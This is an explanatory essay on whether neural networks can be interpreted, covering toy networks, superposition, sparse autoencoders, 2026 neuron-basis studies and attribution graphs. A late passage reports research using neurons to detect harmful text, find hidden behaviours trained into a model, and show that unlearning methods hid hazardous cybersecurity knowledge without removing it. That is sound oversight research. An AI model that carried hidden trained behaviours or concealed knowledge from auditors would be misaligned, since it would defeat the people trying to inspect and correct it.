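# Whether neural networks are interpretable and whether alternatives to deep learning could reach advanced AI

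## The two assumptions and what each would mean

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and the strengths of the connections between them are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers of these units, produced most AI systems in wide use, including the large language models behind today's chatbots. People often make two assumptions about deep learning. The first is that nobody can understand what a trained network computes, and the second is that no other kind of system could reach the same abilities.

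Holding both assumptions rules out responses that holding only one would leave open. If networks were opaque but replaceable, a hospital could wait for something better, and if they were irreplaceable but readable, engineers could find and repair the faults. People who hold both beliefs have neither option, so they start to see the failures of networks as something they have to accept. *The Safety-Critical Standard* (2026), a policy report from the New Lines Institute, calls machine learning a success story but warns that complex models carry no performance guarantees, and that nobody should trust even the most capable of them to run unsupervised where a failure would do harm.

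The second assumption concerns advanced AI, which here means a system with the abilities of the best current networks. These can hold a conversation, write working software from a description, do research-level mathematics and take on tasks their makers never specified. Breadth of ability matters as much as strength, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The system does not have to think as people do or be conscious.

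### A network small enough to read

The artificial neuron dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). Neurons in modern networks work with graded numbers. In a common design, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and the layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers.

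Suppose a network has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and should output 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron of this kind cannot do this, because if each input alone raises the total to 1, both together raise it higher. Two hidden neurons are enough. Neuron A computes the sum of the inputs, and neuron B computes the sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The output is A minus twice B.

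| First input | Second input | A | B | Output (A − 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nine numbers define the network: four weights into the hidden neurons, two weights into the output, and three biases. Each one's purpose is easy to explain. A counts the inputs that are on, B responds only when both are on, and the weight of −2 lets B cancel A's count.

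A person picked those numbers, but gradient descent can find such numbers through repeated small corrections. Suppose the weight from B to the output, *w*, starts at −1. The network then outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is wrong only when both are on, because 2 − 1 = 1 and the right answer is 0. The squared error in that case is (2 + *w*)², and its slope at *w* = −1 is 2. Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the slope from the weight. With a fraction of 0.25, *w* goes from −1 to −1.5 and the output drops from 1 to 0.5. The next step takes *w* to −1.75, and later steps approach −2. Real training adjusts every weight at once, using backpropagation to compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

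The same training procedure can produce a different solution from a different starting point. For example, one hidden neuron could compute the first input minus the second, and the other the second minus the first, with negative results again replaced by zero. The output would then add the two. This network also gets all four answers right, but neither neuron counts anything now. One responds to the first input without the second, and the other to the reverse. If each input is one half, which was not among the four cases, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. Predicting this difference requires looking at the weights, because the layout, the training method and the four correct answers don't provide enough information.

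### What size changes

A large language model runs on the same sort of arithmetic. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a simple optimiser adjusting a hundred billion numbers by trial and error. A person reading one number a second would need more than three thousand years to read them all. The reader would also have less idea what to look for, because the toy problem had a rule that fits in a sentence, while nobody has a comparable rule for which word should come next in an arbitrary text.

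According to Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, people know what a network is made of (matrices, which are grids of numbers), how gradient descent changes those matrices, and what the training aims at, because somebody had to write the code. For a language model, the aim is to predict the next token, roughly a word or part of one. But people don't know what the training put into the matrices. Gyges asked a model for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter and got one. The request and the training data explain why the model wrote a poem about bees, but Gyges cannot say how those particular numbers produced it. *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, similarly says that a network's fixed structure affects what kinds of problem it can handle, while almost all of its functionality comes from training.

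Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, dispute that there is a real gap in our understanding of these systems, and call talk of black boxes inappropriate at best and malicious at worst. They argue that people designed and built the systems, and know both what they are for and what mathematical function they should approximate. Unpredictable behaviour doesn't make neural networks special, they argue, because pendulums and databases can be unpredictable too. They also contend that "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates, and that making AI seem mysterious helps to sell it.

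The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system is meant to achieve, the procedure by which it achieves it, and the physical or numerical parts that carry out the procedure. Guest and colleagues are right about the first and third levels. But the two toy networks, which share a purpose, a layout and a list of correct answers, follow different procedures and give different results on a new input. The procedure therefore remains to be discovered, and it is the level that matters to anyone worried about failures. Some of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. *Why does gradient descent matter?* says that an engineer who hears that nobody understands AI takes this as a remark about the training process, which engineers understand rather well, and is naturally indignant.

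Full readability extends beyond hand-made examples to some small trained networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues, in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks (networks that take in a sequence one step at a time) on simple algorithmic tasks and built a method that automatically converts the trained networks into ordinary Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, then a leading language model, had failed to solve by writing a program. These tasks had compact solutions, so the result is little evidence that a network that writes poems could be converted in the same way.

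### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished several meanings. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person given the input and the weights can work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the nine-number network. Because simulatability depends on a model's size, Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable in this sense, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

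Lipton calls a model decomposable when each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, "A counts the inputs that are on" explains neuron A. Such explanations need care even in simple models. In a weighted sum that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

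Lipton applied another term, algorithmic transparency, to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a weighted sum leads to a unique solution, but deep learning had no such guarantee, and the two toy networks show how several solutions can produce the same correct answers. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's vocabulary and still calls interpretability "ill-defined", but it counts a model as algorithmically transparent when the mathematical process from input to output can be examined. Any network with published weights seems to meet that definition, although a deep network does not meet Lipton's.

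For people who have to rely on a system, two practical senses may matter more. One is whether they can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Lipton cites a model of deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. These patients had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. The other sense is whether people can change the behaviour as they intend. In the toy network, moving one weight from −2 to −1 turns "exactly one" into "at least one". A cruder kind of change works in large models. Researchers at Anthropic found an internal feature in their model Claude that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and held it at a high value. Gyges relates that Claude then brought up the bridge whether or not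 it made sense. The researchers could do this without being able to simulate the model or name most of its parts.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for an output after the model has produced it. It can be useful without revealing the model's mechanism. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions this way, though the workings of their brains are as hidden as those of any network.

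### How strong is the claim that nobody can understand them?

In its mildest form, the first assumption means that neural networks can't be interpreted yet, which is hard to dispute for large models. Gyges estimates that researchers can explain very few of the things language models do with the precision one would expect for a can opener. Better methods could change this, and the assumption in this form doesn't imply that they will or won't.

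"Not in practice" is a claim about how much work interpretation takes. Every word of the bee poem depends on every word of the request, the words before it, a small random factor and the whole network. A computer can trace those dependencies, but Gyges finds that the summary it returns is usually either uninformative or still too much to take in. Whether this holds in general depends on how much detail a question needs. For example, checking that a model ignores an applicant's race takes less work than explaining a poem.

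The strongest form of the claim is that neural networks can't be interpreted even in principle. In a hypothetical on the blog Slate Star Codex, a prisoner asks why he was denied parole and is told that "nobody knows and it’s impossible to find out even in principle". *Neural Networks Are Rather Transparent* (2017) quotes the line as a likely case of confusion. The claim is false for networks in general, since the toy network can be interpreted, but two arguments have been offered for applying it to capable networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* traces the sceptics' position to a belief that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, either in neural networks or in anything that learns something complex. Gyges argues that if a system were as optimised as possible, with nothing wasted, no explanation of it could be shorter than the system itself. Engineers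 routinely delete a good share of a trained network's weights with little loss in performance, which suggests that real networks are some way from meeting this demanding condition.

On the other side, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. *Reading Made-Up Minds* accepts that no one can write a large network's weights by hand, but disputes the pessimistic inference that no one can understand them. A compiled program is also a long list of numbers, and engineers recover its logic with decompilers. The comparison is useful but limited, because a compiled program comes from text that a person wrote and understood, and a network has no such source.

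### What would be replaced?

"Nothing else could do this" is ambiguous too. On the narrowest reading, it means that nothing could replace the transformer, the network architecture behind nearly all current language models. A model with a different architecture would still be a large network trained by gradient descent, with the same questions about its weights.

Someone might instead keep the network and change how it learns. *What Neural Nets Really Are* cites an Axios interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of backpropagation, said he was "deeply suspicious" of it and would "throw it all away and start again". Hinton wanted a better way for networks to learn, but the result would still be a mass of learned weights.

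The most radical proposal replaces neural networks entirely with explicit rules, logic or programs that a computer finds by search. Hybrids are less radical and leave part of the work to a network. Taken literally, the assumption that only neural networks can reach advanced AI is false, because a network running on a computer is already a program, and an ordinary program could in theory carry out the same procedure. The serious version of the assumption is that no other method can find an equally capable system at a cost somebody would pay. Even a successful alternative might be as hard to interpret as a neural network, as some defenders of deep learning expect.

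### "Giant inscrutable matrices" and *Better without AI*

The best-known slogan for the first assumption is Yudkowsky's "giant inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers". *Reading Made-Up Minds* dates it to 2022 and finds the same thought 34 years earlier, in the epilogue that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert added to *Perceptrons*, their critique of early neural networks. The reasoning was that training seems to be the only way to program such a machine, because its weights look meaningless. Yudkowsky is concerned with control, and the companion page to his book argues that engineers who do not understand the AI they have grown are far less able to shape how it will behave. The page claims only that people know very little about the inside of such systems so far, although "inscrutable" could suggest that they can never be understood. Some readers have gone further and concluded that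 AI should be built from other components.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, addresses both assumptions in the web-book *Better without AI* (2023). Its appendix opens with a chapter called "Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful". The summary accompanying the audio edition, *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024), describes neural networks as "poorly understood, unfixably unreliable", expensive, deceptive, hungry for data and inherently limited in what they can do. Of these charges, limited capability has held up least well. In *Fluidity*, the podcast that carries the audiobook, Chapman attributes the poor understanding to the field's practice of trying variations on mechanisms without theory to guide it. He coined "backpropaganda" for the misleading ways of talking about networks that, in his view, justify this practice.

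Yet Chapman does not think networks are beyond understanding. He argues that analysis of image classifiers has shown what they do at run time in terms relevant to the task: given a picture, they check in parallel for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. He limits this finding to "these systems, at least". He also holds that networks "are not inevitable" and that better alternatives should replace them. He says quite different methods could "plausibly" fix the defects of text generators, then asks whether that would be good or bad. His claim about these methods is a conjecture, so it is weaker support than a working alternative would be.

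Chapman's case rests mostly on the word "unfixably", which could apply even to a network that people understand. If a classifier recognises objects by shallow patterns, someone who knows this can explain why it gets an odd photograph wrong, but the classifier will still make the mistake.

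## Whether single neurons carry single concepts

### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers trying to interpret image classifiers began with individual neurons, with encouraging early results. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work going back to 2012 that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. If all neurons had been like that, researchers could have interpreted a network by naming each neuron and following the weights between them, which would have taken patience but few new ideas.

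The best-known obstacle to matching each neuron with a single concept is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons are hard to label, and their connections are hard to interpret. If a later neuron has a large positive weight on the cat-and-car neuron, that weight could help it recognise a pet or a taxi, and the weight's value doesn't show which.

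Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two attempts from 2023 to measure how interpretable they were. At Anthropic, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer language model. The median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used language models to explain neurons automatically, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

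### Five features in two numbers

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed how this could work with a toy network that squeezes a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here *x* is the list of feature values, *W* is a grid of weights, *Wᵀ* is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

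A network can store five features in two numbers by giving each feature an arrow of length 1 in a flat plane, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The first step, *Wx*, adds the arrows of the active features and gives the two coordinates of the sum. Multiplying by *Wᵀ* then measures how far that sum points along each of the five arrows. At most two arrows in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so five arrows have to overlap. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for arrows 144° apart.

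If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five measurements are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Adding a bias of −0.309 brings the two neighbours to zero, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Feature 1 comes out at 0.691, below its original value, and the other four are correctly zero. Other combinations of active features give different results.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
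|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, they reinforce each other and both appear in the output. When two features 144° apart are active, they nearly cancel, so the network outputs zero for both and a false signal of 0.309 for the inactive feature between them. When all five are active, their vectors sum to zero and the network outputs only zeros.

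The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about one in fifty of the inputs with any active feature has more than one, and in about half of those the active features are neighbours, which do no harm. If each is active half the time, 26 of the 31 possible combinations contain more than one feature. The alternative to overlapping is to store two features perfectly and ignore three. With one feature active at a time, that gives an average squared error of 0.6, against about 0.095 for the pentagon, so training that minimises error will favour the pentagon when features are rare. Features in language seem to be rare, because any particular sentence leaves out most of the things a text could be about.

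The two stored numbers are both polysemantic when examined one at a time. If feature 1's arrow lies along the first axis, the first number is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. The features that share a number have nothing in common except the positions of their arrows.

The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but not that large networks rely on it. Its two stored numbers also differ from real neurons in a way that later became important. They don't pass through a ReLU of their own, so rotating the whole pentagon by any angle would change both numbers but leave every output the same. Nothing therefore encourages a feature to line up with either number. In a real hidden layer, the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, so such a rotation would change the result.

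### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers need to find those directions rather than label individual neurons. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary.

Training starts with a recording. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Researchers pass many texts through the model and save these lists, or the activations of some other part. Call one saved list *x*. The encoder subtracts a constant, multiplies by a grid of learned weights, adds a bias and applies a function such as ReLU, which gives a much longer list *f* with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. Most entries have to be zero. Some designs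 push them towards zero during training, and others keep only a fixed number of the largest. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one learned direction for each active feature, scaled by that feature's value. In the classic version, training minimises

loss = (squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt *x*) + λ × (sum of the values in *f*)

The first term penalizes inaccurate copies, and the second penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ leads to fewer features but less accurate copies, and the right balance is a matter of judgement.

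When only one feature is active, a dictionary of five features can recover it from the pentagon. Given the stored numbers (1, 0), an encoder with the same five arrows and bias returns 0.691 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, and a decoder that multiplies by about 1.45 restores (1, 0). With real activations, nobody knows the arrows or their number in advance, so the sparse autoencoder has to learn them from data. This approach assumes that a sparse description is also a meaningful one.

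The results impressed many people. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* says the method shows how a model represents concepts such as friendship, screwdrivers and Paris. According to a summary in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a LessWrong forum discussion, Anthropic found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. The features were active for the same concept across languages and in both text and images. Features with related meanings lay close together. The feature that made Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was near features for other things from San Francisco and California.

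### Plausible features from random networks

A sensible check on any such tool is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained language models and on three randomized versions. The first replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread, the second did the same but kept the weights that convert tokens into numbers and back, and the third was the original model before training began. They also ran a control in which each token got new random numbers every time it appeared, so there was nothing consistent to find.

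Tens of thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so Heap and colleagues followed common practice and used a language model instead. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, they gave the language model example texts, and it wrote an explanation of what activated the feature. They then gave it texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. Researchers usually take accurate judgments as a sign that the feature is interpretable.

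In the larger models, features from scrambled networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. Features from scrambled networks scored noticeably worse only in the smaller models. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and scrambled networks differed in what their features responded to. In scrambled networks, features at every depth tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. A random network still passes along the identity of each word, so an autoencoder can recover "this is the word *bridge*" from it and get a good explanation score. The test therefore counts against the scoring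 method, and any claim that rests on it, more than against every feature that sparse autoencoders have found. The Golden Gate experiment, for example, changed the model's behaviour, and that effect could be seen without a good explanation score.

### A hundred neurons for a verb

Sparse autoencoders have other drawbacks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret. Features also split into several narrower ones or absorb one another's cases, so polysemanticity returns in the dictionary. These drawbacks would be worth accepting if neurons were impossible to interpret, and Arora and colleagues tested whether they were.

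Arora and colleagues used a grammar task on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and lower after "The parent". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type of sentence, they took 300 pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the gap remained on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, disabling only the chosen neurons to see whether the gap collapsed.

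A circuit of about 100 neurons could control the choice of verb, and one of about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, even though the autoencoders had eight times as many units as the activations they described.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders. The first is that previous studies treated the output of the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, as "the neurons". The MLP produces this output by mixing its neurons' activations through another grid of weights. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the mixing, circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. They suggest this is because the nonlinear step acts on each activation separately, a property that the toy model's stored numbers lack. The second reason is that the usual method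 of estimating contributions, which averages slopes at several points between the two sentences, is noisy. Replacing it with a method that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers closed the remaining gap.

The task is narrow. Measuring only the gap between "is" and "are" leaves out everything that led the model to predict a verb, and a small circuit for one grammatical choice doesn't imply a small circuit for writing an essay. But Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of a slightly longer problem, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, and changed the answer by adjusting those neurons.

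### A second look at the evidence for superposition

Cammarata went further in October, in what he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He helped build the original case for superposition at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He argues that he and others misread the evidence.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Cammarata now traces the two responses of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In another famous example, from 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in an odd combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second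 circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata also retrained the network. Its last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons, which he blames on an architecture that made the later layers overflow and on weak tools for looking at them. With standard later improvements and the same size and training data, he reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in small networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and that larger networks divided these among more specific neurons. If superposition were the explanation, the small networks should have had to combine unrelated things in the same neurons. This is good evidence about one image classifier, and it removes an example that had been influential in the field. Language models, which have to store a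 great many facts, may not behave the same way.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or negative activation, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of weights.

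Cammarata explains the remaining messiness by proposing that neurons grow like branches, with new responses developing from earlier ones. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" during training came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its responses are connected by how they developed. On this account, knowing one thing a neuron responds to is a useful clue to the others, whereas under superposition it reveals almost nothing about them, because the network could have combined them in many other ways.

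The 90% figure counts poles separately, which makes neurons look tidier. A neuron that responded to cats when positive and cars when negative would count as two tidy poles. As Cammarata points out, the figure also depends on how many weak responses the auditor includes and what the auditor accepts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could count that as one job or three. Cammarata also says that the samples he has examined most closely are small, and that he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

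### Switching off the weak activations

Goodfire's companion study, by Tigges and colleagues, tested the idea more precisely in November. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme.

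To find out what the strong activations were for, they then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. This let them sort each neuron's activity into "modes" with different roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. For instance, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

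AI agents next ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested. A language model given a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because even a description as vague as "American geography" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and substitute activations predicted from the description, token by token. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could have repaired. The descriptions also helped a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests are more demanding than the scoring that Heap and colleagues criticised, because a description that named a plausible topic but missed the neuron's role would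 produce a poor substitute for the neuron.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

A neuron can seem to mix unrelated concepts if one looks only at what activates it. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these contributions as well as the inputs.

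One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). An automatically generated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers an older worry that each layer encodes concepts in its own way. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had said, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the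 neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them.

This agrees with Cammarata's view but makes it more modest. The words "at once" matter because a neuron can still take part in unrelated tasks at different times, as the John neuron does. Knowing what such a neuron is doing on a given occasion requires looking at the rest of the network.

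### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

Tigges and colleagues took their pruning figures from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed rose.

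| Model family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own figure also changes when its model's shared expert, which processes every token, is included. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. Counting it, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% implied by the headline. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

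The router in a mixture-of-experts model may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only a narrow range of tokens, that expert's neurons will seem selective whatever they compute. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

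Another problem with using loss as the yardstick, Lucius Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, is that the same small change in output can hide more destruction in a more capable model. He suggested that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits and the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and pruning multiplies the model's loss on those tokens by ten. If those tokens were of average difficulty before, total loss would rise by only 0.9%, yet that skill could be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

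*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an older design, meant to make language models' neurons more readable, that discouraged superposition but reduced performance. An extra step that rescales the activations restored performance, but Anthropic came to suspect that part of the improvement came from superposition returning through the smaller activations. The pruning result shows that small activations in Goodfire's model contribute little to its predictions on average, but it doesn't rule out that they carry many features that are each rarely needed.

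### Named neurons and unexplained behaviour

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, including from one researcher who told MIT Technology Review it was a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI, which discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, also took an interest. Others were much less impressed. Stanford researcher Chris Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change in the overall outlook.

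Potts criticises interpretability research without being hostile to it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he compares doing without a theory of how models work to doing epidemiology without genetics, and urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy ones. The word "hunch" fits the October essay better than the studies by Arora, Tigges and Shone, which include controlled interventions. His other complaint, about the underlying problems, is harder to answer.

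There is no agreed way to measure understanding as a percentage, so Hilton's number is best taken as a judgement that almost everything remains to be explained. That judgement is compatible with the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because knowing a neuron's name explains little about how the network combines it with others.

In the nine-number toy network, changing one output weight from −2 to −1 made the network compute "at least one" instead of "exactly one". The hidden neurons stayed the same and their names were still accurate, so someone who had only the list of names couldn't tell the two versions apart.

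At 286,000 neurons per token, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one word would be longer than most novels, even if it used only one word for each neuron. If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen held there, the 2 to 4% of cases he doesn't understand would be about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons per token. The account would also have to explain attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, which these studies of MLP neurons don't cover. And descriptions that repair 73% of the damage from one missing neuron might do much worse if they replaced all the neurons together, because errors in early layers would feed into later ones.

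Cammarata concedes some of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that the news is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. His claim about method is more defensible. If neurons are usable as they are, researchers can experiment on the network itself instead of training a second network and then wondering which of its features are real. That would save a lot of work and remove one source of error, but researchers would still have to explain how the neurons interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has long aimed both to find interpretable components and to describe how they interact to produce behaviour. The 2026 neuron studies made much more progress on finding components than on describing their interactions.

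How much this matters depends on what people want from interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, returns to the goals that Anthropic's researchers described in 2021. They hoped to explain the harmful behaviours that people keep discovering in models long after training, and perhaps to anticipate such behaviours in models not yet built. Descriptions tested on ordinary text give limited help with this, because the worrying cases arise when a model receives unusual input. The reply also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the same methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

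Named neurons are already useful for some narrower purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by what activated them and what they contributed, with no extra training, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had tried to make forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

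## How much of a network's computation can be traced

Tracing a computation means following it from input to output and working out what each part contributed. This takes a few seconds in the nine-number toy network, because each hidden neuron's contribution to the output is its activation times one weight. The same multiplication works in a large language model, but the computation from prompt to next word passes through dozens of layers and, in some models, hundreds of thousands of active neurons per token.

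### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of what contributed to one output token, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for making one. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it is given. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024, has 30 million features.

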